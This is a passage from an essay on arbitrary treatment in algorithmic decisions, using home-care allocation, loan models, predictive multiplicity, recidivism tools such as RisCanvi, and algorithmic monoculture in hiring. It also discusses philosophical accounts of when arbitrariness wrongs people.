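It can also be impossible to meet every constraint at once. Nozick's side constraints mostly tell people what not to do, so an official can usually respect them all by doing nothing. But an agency may not have the resources to meet every entitlement to help. If seven clients are each entitled to 20 hours, the agency needs 140 and has only 120. A program that treats each entitlement as a constraint will find no solution, and the officials will have to decide who gets less than 20 hours.

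A program with penalties does give an answer, but it may not be fair. If every missing hour carries the same high penalty, all plans that hand out the full 120 hours within people's entitlements have the same total penalty, for 20 missing hours. The program will then choose the plan that loses the least benefit, taking all 20 hours from the client who gains least per hour, probably Dee. To share out the shortfall, the designers would have to increase the penalty with each further missing hour for the same client.

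Systems that make repeated decisions often have constraints on averages. Bowling and colleagues discuss a standard framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process, in which a system maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits. They show that the resulting preferences can break independence, the expected-utility axiom that a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion.

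In the home-care example, suppose Dee must get at least 20 hours a week on average. The agency prefers giving her 20 hours, for a benefit of 106, to giving her none, because giving her none breaks the rule. Now suppose the agency must choose between two coin tosses. In both, tails gives Dee 40 hours, for a benefit of 96. In the first toss, heads gives her 20 hours, so she averages 30 hours and the average benefit is 101. In the second, heads gives her none, so she averages 20 hours, which satisfies the rule, and the average benefit is 106. The agency now prefers the second toss, although it includes the plan the agency rejected before. The rule also allows Dee to go without help in half of all weeks, so a guarantee meant to protect her has to apply to every week.

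Limits on averages can also make it best to treat people differently at random. Suppose each assessment visit takes 2 hours and does 1 unit of good. The budget allows an average of 1 hour per applicant, and all applicants look the same on file. Visiting everyone would exceed the budget, so the best policy based on the files alone is to toss a coin for each applicant. Visiting every second applicant would do just as much good, but it would also separate people for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Without the limit, visiting everyone would be best, so the constraint produces arbitrary treatment in the basic sense.

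### Keeping several objectives apart

The agency could keep a separate score for each thing it cares about instead of using one formula. Suppose it scores plans on both admissions and pain, and Dee's figure is 0.4 for admissions and 1.1 for pain. Each of the other clients has the same figure on both scales. Ana and Ben get 40 hours each in all the plans below.

| Hours for Cai | Hours for Dee | Admissions score | Pain score |
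|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 116 | 116 |
| 20 | 20 | 106 | 120 |
| 0 | 40 | 96 | 124 |

Each hour moved from Cai to Dee lowers the admissions score by 0.5 and raises the pain score by 0.2. In whole hours, there are 41 such plans, which give Dee anywhere from 0 to 40 hours. They form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of plans where the agency cannot improve one score without worsening the other.

The agency could choose a plan by weighting the scores. If pain has less than about 71% of the weight, the best plan gives Dee nothing, and if it has more, she gets 40 hours and Cai gets nothing. No weighting makes the equal split better than all the other plans. The agency can get the equal split by requiring a pain score of at least 120 and then maximising the admissions score. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward cannot generally express this kind of rule.

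A *lexical* method ranks the objectives and uses the second only to break ties on the first. If avoiding admissions comes first, Dee gets nothing however severe her pain. Lexical priority works better for goals that the agency can meet in full, because once Dee has her 20 hours, the agency can use the rest for other purposes. But it still fails when the agency cannot guarantee those hours, since a carer may fall ill. If Dee's entitlement took strict priority, the agency would keep adding reserve staff for her to make a missed visit slightly less likely, and Ana, Ben and Cai would get whatever remained.

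Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that multi-objective methods only postpone the weighing of values. Following Berlin, Spizzirri holds that there are no correct weights. A system can keep the whole frontier without ranking the plans on it, but it has to choose one when it acts. If it uses weights, its designers have put the values on a common scale. If it picks arbitrarily, they can no longer claim that it acts on people's values. It could ask a person each time, but Spizzirri thinks this is impractical for large numbers of decisions. A higher-level rule for settling conflicts would not help, since people disagree about those rules too.

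The agency must choose one of the 41 plans. But postponing the choice is useful, because whoever makes it can see how many more admissions and how much more pain relief come with each hour given to Dee. A person does not have to be asked every time, since a committee could set the weights once a year for thousands of decisions.

Spizzirri would object that the weights are still fixed between reviews. The trap in the paper's title arises when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and regular updates only replace one fixed target with another. But Spizzirri is mainly concerned with highly capable autonomous systems, and accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring. A home-care allocator is such a tool, as long as someone actually monitors it.

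### If people set the weights

A pluralist can accept weights set by a committee or a vote, because they record a decision about what to do this year and need not measure how much pain relief is really worth. Clients who dislike the result also know whom to hold responsible. This partly answers the complaint that officials impose their own scale on everyone.

With two objectives, a vote can also avoid the cycles associated with Arrow's theorem. Voters choose only one number, the share of the weight that goes to pain. If everyone prefers shares closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats any other share in a majority vote. With three or more objectives, cycles are possible again.

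Voting on even a single weight works poorly, because voters may not see how it affects the plan. In the example, raising the weight from 10% to 70% leaves the plan unchanged, but raising it from 70% to 72% reverses it. The agency would do better to show people the plans and the hours each client would get.

Only Cai and Dee can lose care through the choice of plan, because Ana and Ben get 40 hours under every plan on the frontier. If all four clients vote and Cai and Dee each vote for their own care, Ana and Ben's votes decide the outcome. If they choose to minimise admissions, Dee can rely only on her 20-hour entitlement, which protects her only if the same vote cannot remove it. If they choose to minimise pain, Cai, who has no entitlement, gets nothing.

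## Why equally accurate models decide differently about the same person

No matter how the clients vote, the agency needs a model to estimate how much an hour of care would help each person. Engineers judge such a model by its average error, but many models can have the same average error, so the care Dee gets may depend on which one the agency happens to use.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants and trains two models to predict who repays. Each model is wrong about 100 people, including 40 whom both models get wrong.

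| | Model B is right | Model B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A is right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Model A is wrong** | 60 | 40 |

Because there are only two possible predictions, the models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so they disagree about 120 people. Both have an error rate of 10%, and an objective that counts errors gives the lender no reason to prefer either. For those 120 people, the choice of model decides whether they get the loan. This is *predictive multiplicity*, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person.

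This tie is harder to notice than the earlier one between Ana and Ben, because each model produces a definite decision for everyone. A lender that trains only model A can tell a refused applicant which facts the model used, but may never find out that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

### Measuring the disagreement

The *Rashomon set* contains all models whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Researchers allow a tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on past records may do better on new people.

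Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures of disagreement, both of which start from the model in use:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the agency switched to a single other model in the set.

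Suppose the lender uses model A and finds a third model, C, that also makes 100 errors. C disagrees with A about 60 people, including 20 of the 120 people A and B disagree about. Discrepancy is 12%, because switching to B would change the most predictions, 120. Ambiguity is 16%, because 160 people would get a different answer from B, C or both.

Marx and colleagues proved that discrepancy can be at most twice the error rate of the best model plus the tolerance. Two models with 100 errors each can disagree about at most 200 people, and only if they share no errors. Ambiguity can be much higher. In an example based on theirs, 100 defendants fall into four equal groups according to their answers to two yes-or-no questions, and those with exactly one yes reoffend. A model that adds up points for each answer can get at most three of the groups right. Four such models tie for best, and each is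 wrong about a different group. Any two disagree about 50 defendants, and every defendant's prediction depends on which model the court uses.

The researchers also fitted simple models to ProPublica's data on defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best but gave different predictions from it for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These figures describe the researchers' models, not COMPAS.

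### Where the differences come from

Some of the variation comes from chance in training. Engineers usually start a neural network with random numbers, which a *seed* determines, and then adjust them step by step. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much the seed matters for medical images. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five image collections. The copies in each set of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound models had 546 training images, compared with nearly 12,000 for blood cells.

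The copies may not all have been equally good. The researchers' main test distinguished only two of the 1,000 copies from the best in their group, but the test is conservative, and the breast collection had only 156 test images. In an image-by-image comparison, only 12% of the other copies in one abdominal-scan group were indistinguishable from the best. So some of the disagreement was probably between better and worse copies. A hospital would still have had trouble choosing the better ones, because copies that did well on the images set aside for model selection often did worse on the final test.

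Models also depend on which people happen to be in the training data. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with *self-consistency*, the chance that two models agree about a given person when they are trained in the same way on different samples of equal size. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes and extends the measure. If 80 of 100 models approve Ben, two drawn at random agree about him 68% of the time. If 50 approve him, they agree 49% of the time, so a figure near 50% means his result is close to a coin toss. Like Marx and colleagues, Cooper's team reported substantial disagreement on standard research datasets.

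The same people in the data could have had different outcomes. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying either repaid or did not, and the lender's records show only what happened. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) measure how far a person's predicted probability would move if chance had produced other outcomes. Because those outcomes can't be observed, the researchers train a model, use its probabilities to generate artificial outcomes, train a new model on those, and repeat. They estimate the movement from the spread of a person's predictions across the new models, and call the variance of those predictions *regret*.

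In a simple case where *n* people share the same description and each has a probability *p* of repaying, the variance of the estimated repayment rate is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 50%, the estimate typically moves by half a percentage point in a group of 10,000 people and by 10 points in a group of 25. Chance therefore affects the estimates more for people in unusual circumstances, because fewer people share their description.

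George and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 13 million home loans from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae. For 98% of the loans, the estimated probability of a late payment would typically move by less than one percentage point. But the remaining 2% is about 260,000 loans, and the least stable estimate would typically move by about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind on payments were more likely to have unstable estimates. The method can miss instability, because a model that wrongly gives every outcome a probability of 0 or 1 will generate the same outcomes each time.

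Engineers add further variation when they prepare the data. Records often have gaps, which engineers can fill with an average, the most common value or an estimate from similar people. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) found in *Data as a Lever* that this choice could move ambiguity from 14% to 24% in data on Americans' incomes, with little effect on accuracy. They designed some of their methods to raise or lower ambiguity, so the usual options would probably make less difference.

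Finally, a small change in a score can reverse a decision if it crosses a threshold, as when Dee got nothing at an estimate of 0.89 and 40 hours at 0.91. The threshold may itself be arbitrary within a range. A lender might make the same number of mistakes with a threshold of 60% as with one of 65%, approving more people who default at the lower threshold and refusing more who would have repaid at the higher one.

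Counting only changed decisions can also miss large changes in the estimates behind them. If the threshold for a loan is a 60% estimated chance of repayment, an applicant whose estimate falls from 61% to 59% loses the loan and is counted, while one whose estimate falls from 90% to 70% keeps it and is not. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore defines versions of ambiguity and discrepancy that count everyone whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount.

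### The reference-class problem

A defendant may have no single true probability of missing court for these models to estimate. This is an example of the *reference-class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that any event belongs to many classes of similar events, and that its probability may differ from one class to another.

Suppose a court has records of 200 defendants, 60 of whom missed their court date.

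| | Missed court before | Never missed court before | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 25** | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| **25 or over** | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
| **All** | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

A new defendant is 22 and has never missed court. His probability of missing it is 50% going by his age, 10% going by his record, and 20% going by both. All three methods are *calibrated*, which means their predictions for the 200 people add up to the 60 who missed court. Using both facts seems best because it uses more information, but the court could also consider his job, his address and how far he lives from the courthouse. Each extra fact leaves fewer similar people in the records, until he is the only person in the group and the court doesn't yet know his outcome.

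In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability depends on a prediction method, made up of a way of describing the case and a way of turning that description into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably took the figure from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have put her in a different category. People who agree on the description may still arrive at different probabilities, since two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person.

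Some philosophers believe that events have objective chances that do not depend on how anyone describes them. Höltgen replies that even if quantum physics gave a coin toss such a chance, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to work it out. Gambling odds look objective mainly because extra information rarely changes them.

If Höltgen is right, better data can solve only part of the problem. A court with millions of records could estimate the frequency for people under 25 precisely but would still have to decide whether to use that class. Höltgen does not think this is a serious difficulty, because people can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases they care about. That works for an official who wants to know how many defendants will turn up next month, but it is less helpful to the 22-year-old, who may be jailed under one calibrated method and released under another.

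### The study of RisCanvi in Catalonia

Equally accurate models need not disagree about many people. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff assess whether inmates will return to prison after release. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and trained new models, separate from RisCanvi, that give whole-number points for facts about each person. They kept 78 models that were nearly as accurate as their best and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

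Two models drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though the points they gave for the same fact varied widely. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Because all the disagreement fell on about 30% of people, two models drawn at random agreed about a person in that group only about 70% of the time.

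Singh and Castillo also worked out the least agreement that is mathematically possible. If *r* of the 78 models are wrong about someone, then *r* × (78 − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is highest when errors are spread evenly over people, and lowest when the models are all wrong about the same people. For a large set of models with an average error rate of *e*, the minimum agreement is about 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*). Before the researchers selected for equal error rates between groups, the new models were wrong about roughly 35% of the people released in 2019. If the 78 had a similar error rate, they could have agreed as little as 54% of the time.

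The 78 models did much better than that because they tended to be wrong about the same people. If all 78 wrongly predict that a prisoner will reoffend, the result is consistent, but that prisoner has at least as much to complain about as one whose result varies from model to model.

### Why the findings differ

The figures in these studies range from about 1% to 50%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

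| Study | What varied | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Any simple model close to the best | People affected by the choice of model | 44% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | Random seed, with 50 copies of each network | Images on which the copies did not all agree | 1.2% to 50% |
| George and colleagues | Chance in past outcomes | Loans whose estimate typically moves by a percentage point or more | 2% |
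| Ganesh and colleagues | How engineers fill gaps, with up to 100 models for each method | People about whom at least two good models disagree | 14% to 24% |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 newly trained models | People about whom the models did not all agree | About 30% |

For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate model that would give that person the opposite prediction, then checked whether its accuracy was close enough to the best model's. The teams that trained a limited number of models could count only the disagreements among those models, and training more could only have raised the count. As Singh and Castillo acknowledge, even if 78 models agree, a 79th might not. The 44% and 30% figures therefore do not establish that predictions about Catalan prisoners are more stable than predictions about American defendants.

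Models that make fewer errors also have less room to disagree. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved from a smaller network to a larger one, accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and total disagreement hardly changed, but about 5% of the images moved into or out of the group on which copies disagreed. A hospital that upgraded its software could see the same statistics as before while different patients got unstable results.

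Extra requirements may also reduce disagreement by excluding some models. In the Catalan study, the models could not lower a person's risk score because of an unfavourable fact, and they had to have similar error rates for different groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements partly explain the high agreement, since earlier researchers required only accuracy.

The choice of tolerance can reverse a finding. Earlier studies found more disagreement when outcomes were harder to predict, because they counted a model as good if its error was close to that of the best model for the task. Ganesh and colleagues kept the same error limit for every version of a dataset and found the opposite. If the limit is 12% error, for example, noisier data pushes some models over it, so fewer remain to disagree. An agency using a fixed limit could therefore report lower ambiguity after making its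 data worse.

### Averaging many models

An agency can train many models and follow the majority. Suppose 55% of the near-optimal models would approve Ben's loan. A single model drawn at random approves it 55% of the time, while the majority of 1,001 independently drawn models approves it about 99.9% of the time. A majority vote works less well when the models are more evenly split. If only 51% of them would approve the loan, the majority of 1,001 refuses it about one time in four.

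Averaging makes the result easier to repeat, but it does not remove the doubt about Ben, since 45% of equally good models would still refuse him. Averaging also leaves the errors that most models share. Singh and Castillo add that a large collection of models is harder to interpret than a single scorecard, which matters when a prisoner wants to know why his score is high.

### Abstaining when models disagree

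The lender could also use models A and B together and decide automatically only when they agree. They agree about 880 applicants and are both wrong about 40 of them, so the error rate for automatic decisions falls from 10% to 4.5%. Staff have to decide the other 120 cases. Either model alone would be wrong about 60 of these, so staff reduce the total number of errors if they get more than half of them right. But these may be the hardest applicants to judge, and human decisions about the same case can also vary widely, as the insurance underwriters' premiums did.

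Lockfisch and colleagues tested a strict version of this rule, in which groups of two, five or ten networks gave an answer only when they all agreed and otherwise abstained. The answers were generally more accurate and more stable than those of single networks, although stability fell for some designs on breast ultrasound. On X-rays, the networks still agreed on some wrong answers, which this rule cannot prevent.

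The main drawback of abstaining when models disagree is the number of people left without an automatic decision. If 90% of models would give a patient the same answer, two models chosen at random agree about that patient 82% of the time, but ten all agree only 35% of the time. If an agency abstained whenever any near-optimal model disagreed, the share of people left undecided would equal the ambiguity. That share would be 44% for models like those Marx and colleagues fitted to the COMPAS data, and the court would need enough staff to decide nearly half its cases by hand.

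George and colleagues suggest that a system abstain when a person's estimated probability is unstable, a method that does not require a vote. In their tests on partly artificial data, the remaining predictions were usually more accurate. But people in small groups tend to have less stable estimates, so they would more often have to wait for a human decision.

### Giving people the most favourable score

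Singh and Castillo propose that prisons give each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, so that an inmate counts as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them as one. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

The table compares this rule with the deployed tool and with the average of ten new models trained without it.

| Results for people released in 2019 | RisCanvi | New models, used singly | Lowest score of 78 models |
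|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

About 29% of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with using a single new model, the lowest-score rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more reoffenders. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the error rates don't measure. RisCanvi was correct about as often as the lowest-score rule, mainly because it flagged very few people, and it missed most of those who reoffended.

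When the researchers gave equal weight to accuracy on reoffenders and on non-reoffenders, taking the lowest score also did better than averaging the scores, taking the highest or choosing a model at random. Part of the reason may be specific to their data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because nobody could yet know who would stay out of prison for five years. This probably led the models to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score corrected some of the error. Raising the threshold on a single model might have had some of the same effect.

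The result depends heavily on which models the agency includes, since adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it. In the earlier example of 100 defendants in four groups, at least one of the four best models would clear each group, so the rule would clear all 100, including the 50 who go on to reoffend. Someone would have to decide how many models to include and how accurate they must be, and a prison service that wanted fewer releases could include fewer models.

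Singh and Castillo recommend the rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating a person's risk harms that person. It is less useful for dividing a fixed supply. The home-care agency could use each client's highest benefit estimate from any near-optimal model, which might raise Dee's from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the estimates for Ana, Ben and Cai stayed the same or rose too, the 120 hours would still go to them.

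## When arbitrary treatment wrongs a person

If a lender's model refuses Ben a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, he loses it because of a choice that had nothing to do with him. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one arbitrary decision like this usually wrongs nobody, though many people would call it unfair. In their view, the moral problem arises when the same flawed rule excludes a person nearly everywhere.

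### Senses of "arbitrary"

Besides the basic sense of "arbitrary", in which no relevant fact about the person explains the decision, Creel and Hellman consider three others, mainly with employers and lenders in mind. A decision may be *unpredictable*, so that people cannot plan around it; *unconstrained* by any rule fixed in advance; or *unreasonable*, by which they mean that the method serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. They reject the stricter view that a lender needs a reason that serves the public or the borrower. If a lender has a duty to serve either, the wrong is breaking that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing.

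Pettit's republican theory uses "arbitrary" in another sense, which applies to power more than to single decisions. Someone's power over you is arbitrary if they can use it without having to take your interests into account. An official who could cut Dee's hours on a whim has arbitrary power over her even if he never uses it.

A decision can be arbitrary in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a lender's records include only a few graduates of a small college, all of whom happened to default, and the lender's model now rejects every applicant who went there.

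| Sense | Is the refusal arbitrary? |
|---|---|
| Basic | Yes, because the college has no bearing on whether this applicant will repay |
| Unpredictable | Only if applicants cannot find out the rule |
| Unconstrained | No, because the model applies the same rule to everyone |
| Unreasonable | Yes, if the lender had evidence that another model would serve it better |
| Republican | Yes, if nobody can make the lender answer for the rule |

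### Why one refusal may wrong nobody

Predictable decisions help people plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that people generally have a right to them. Suppose an employer advertises certain qualifications, interviews three people who have them, realises that the job requires something else and hires a fourth person. The employer does not seem to have wronged the three, although they relied on the advertisement.

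An algorithm always follows a rule, so applicants can rarely complain that it is unconstrained, but they may complain that they cannot understand the rule. Explanations are valuable because they can expose discrimination, let people correct errors in their records and show them how to do better next time. These benefits do not depend on a general right to non-arbitrary treatment.

The complaint that a method is unreasonable is more promising. To establish it, a good borrower who was refused a loan has to show that the lender had evidence of a better method. The refusal alone is not enough, because every method makes some mistakes. Even with that evidence, her complaint is that the lender should have pursued its own profits more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why it owes *her* that.

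They think an appeal to treating like cases alike reduces to a complaint they have already rejected. The legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not equally suited to a basketball team. If a firm that wants good widget makers recognises her ability but not his, the complaint is again that its method serves its purpose badly.

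Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. An employer who rejects people because of their race wrongs them even if race helps to predict what the employer wants, so arbitrariness is not what makes the rejection wrong. An employer may also wrong applicants by breaking a promise about how it will choose. In criminal justice, defendants have other rights that make non-arbitrary treatment important.

The argument is convincing for a lender that acts only for itself. It also clears the lender in Ben's case, since no other model would have served the lender better. But it does not easily apply to the home-care agency, which exists to serve its clients. If the agency's method serves them badly, Dee can complain that the agency has failed in a duty to her.

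### The same refusal everywhere

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and it always judges an applicant the same way, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, a good applicant who applies to all ten gets one wrongful rejection on average, so auditors can't distinguish the two cases by checking each employer's error rate.

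It also matters when models share only some of their mistakes. If ten different models have a common flaw that makes them all reject the same 1% of good applicants, the share of good applicants rejected by all ten is at least 100 million times what it would be if the models' mistakes were independent.

Creel and Hellman argue that losing so many opportunities for work or credit damages a person's life enough to need a justification. There is some justification, though perhaps not enough, when the model that excludes the person serves employers well, but none when it relies on accidental patterns. On this view the exclusion is the moral problem, and arbitrariness matters because it removes a possible justification.

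Employers may make the same mistakes because they buy from the same vendor. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used one firm, HireVue, to screen candidates. Separate vendors may also train their models on the same data and pick up the same accidental patterns. One program that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner stamped on its images. The word was linked to pneumonia because patients with the disease were more likely to have arrived by ambulance and been scanned on the way.

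### Employers can lose as well

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same components or data. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one decision-maker's alternative.

An example simpler than their model shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Chance determines which firm chooses first. A correct ranking puts the applicants in that order, and a mistaken one moves the best applicant to last place. Each firm's own staff make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's staff. A shared program makes it 10% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

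| | The other firm uses its own staff | The other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its own staff** | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| **This firm uses the program** | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other does, so neither gains by giving it up alone. But when both use it, each averages 5.00, compared with 5.30 if both relied on their staff. Both firms overlook the best applicant 10% of the time with the program, but only 4% of the time with separate staff, because then both rankings have to be wrong.

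### Evidence from language models

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors (2022) found that machine-learning systems built from shared components can produce similar results for the same people. Connor Toups and co-authors (2023) reported a similar pattern in systems already in use. More recently, researchers have examined whether employers could avoid the problem by choosing different language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different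 companies. As models improve, switching vendors may therefore offer less protection against repeated mistakes.

The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 real CVs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top-rated quarter for the same job. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit, so the 20% figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

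A second simulation partly supports monoculture. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg had predicted that shared rankings would help applicants on average, because firms would compete for the same people, who could then choose the jobs they liked best. In simulated markets with 30 jobs for 60 applicants, those who found work did get jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find work when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. A shared model may therefore be fairer to people who lack the time to apply widely.

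These benefits do not address Creel and Hellman's concern, which is about the people who get no offers. Still, the simulation does show a limit to their argument. More varied decisions can stop the same people from losing every time, but if there are 30 jobs for 60 people, 30 people will go without however the firms choose.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They compared the *base* version of each of ten open models, which has only learned to predict text, with the version after *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer well. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of applicants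 who were systemically excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would have been about 1% if each model had been equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the other models.

Most of the increase probably reflects agreement about qualifications. One of the two applicants had to lose each time, and agreement on the weaker one is not a mistake. The results for age are more worrying. When Bone and colleagues gave the same profiles different graduation dates, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older versions but only 14.5% of the younger ones. The study used short lists of jobs, degrees and skills instead of full CVs, and models small enough to run on one chip, so the exact rates may not hold for the tools employers buy. Still, an employer that tested only its own model could not discover that its rivals' models disfavoured the same people.

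### Whether a single decision owes a reason

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe bureaucracy as partly a protection against arbitrary treatment. Fixed rules stop officials from deciding similar cases differently, and procedures require officials to use relevant information, give reasons and hear challenges. The law often requires a government to have a rational basis for its rules, because people usually cannot take their case to another decision-maker.

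A public agency with a monopoly has the reach that Creel and Hellman fear from a shared hiring model. Dee cannot apply to nine other home-care agencies, so a single refusal shuts her out. Both accounts can therefore support a duty to give her a reason, which narrows the dispute.

They disagree about private firms. Barocas and co-authors accept that the law often lets companies decide arbitrarily, but think we would not tolerate an employer who chose people by the colour of their sneakers, because this shows a lack of respect for applicants even if they can apply elsewhere. The argument is persuasive about sneakers, because the employer is not taking a serious decision seriously. It is weaker against a lender that tests its models carefully and then has to choose between two equally good ones. The lender can explain why it uses a model of that quality, although it has no reason to prefer one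 to the other.

### The right to be treated as an individual

A person may also object that a model judges him by what other people did. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that any decision can avoid this. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* illustrates his point with a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other owners of red sports cars have had many accidents. If the insurer puts a recording device in his car, his premium may fall, but only because drivers with similar recordings have had few accidents. The insurer still compares him with a group, so his real complaint was that it had ignored a relevant fact, namely how he drives.

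If that is all the right amounts to, it has limits. Extra facts cost money to collect, may invade people's privacy, and eventually leave too few similar cases to learn from. But people can often supply an important fact at almost no cost, and a program may have no way to record it. When one system for deciding who got a state-funded carer asked about foot problems, an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

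The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson defends a fuller version of the right. He thinks treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not judging their future choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose. This explains why some facts about a person matter more than others. A court that jailed a 22-year-old because half the defendants his age miss court, and ignored his own perfect attendance, would fail this test even if its predictions were accurate on average. Eidelson's account is less helpful to Dee, because her low score comes from a permanent condition she did not choose and her complaint is therefore about need.

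*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws on the political thinker Hannah Arendt. In her view, people reveal who they are through speech and action, and a list of their features cannot capture this. They can also begin something new that cannot be predicted from records of the past. The article argues that algorithms could leave people fewer occasions to exchange arguments as equals and decide together, even if nobody objected that the algorithms were biased. This is a good reason to leave some decisions to discussion, but it does not show that every loan applicant has a right to a discussion.

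### Keeping other routes open

If the wrong is mainly exclusion, making each model less arbitrary will not be enough. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a decision point that people must get through to reach other opportunities. They discuss Bernard Williams's imaginary society in which only warriors have wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 selects the warriors. Giving every child the same training would make the contest fairer, but a child whose talent was for music would still have no way to gain wealth or esteem.

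A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and controls access strictly. Jain and colleagues think severe bottlenecks need attention even when the test for getting through is accurate and well justified. As a remedy, they propose *algorithmic pluralism*, in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's opportunities. Having many vendors, models or selection criteria helps only if different people get chances as a result. In principle, one algorithm could be enough if it gave 99% of people good lives and excluded a different 1% each year.

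This is a sensible test, because ten employers with ten different models offer little variety if all ten reject the same person. But employers may have to accept less accurate decisions to pass it. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best-rated applicants most often when each used a recent model, although those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones. An employer has little reason to give up that advantage for people it will never hire, so regulators would probably have to act.

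Creel and Hellman suggest adding variety without losing accuracy by keeping several equally good models and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose one model recognises every qualified applicant except Alice, and another recognises everyone except Juan. If ten employers all use the second model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks between the two at random, the chance that all ten reject him is 1 in 1,024. However, the method cannot help anyone whom all the good models reject.

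### Diamond's coin

Randomness may also be fair in itself. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. An official can give it to Ana or toss a coin. If a transplant counts as one unit of benefit for either of them, the expected totals are:

Give it to Ana: 1

Toss a coin: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

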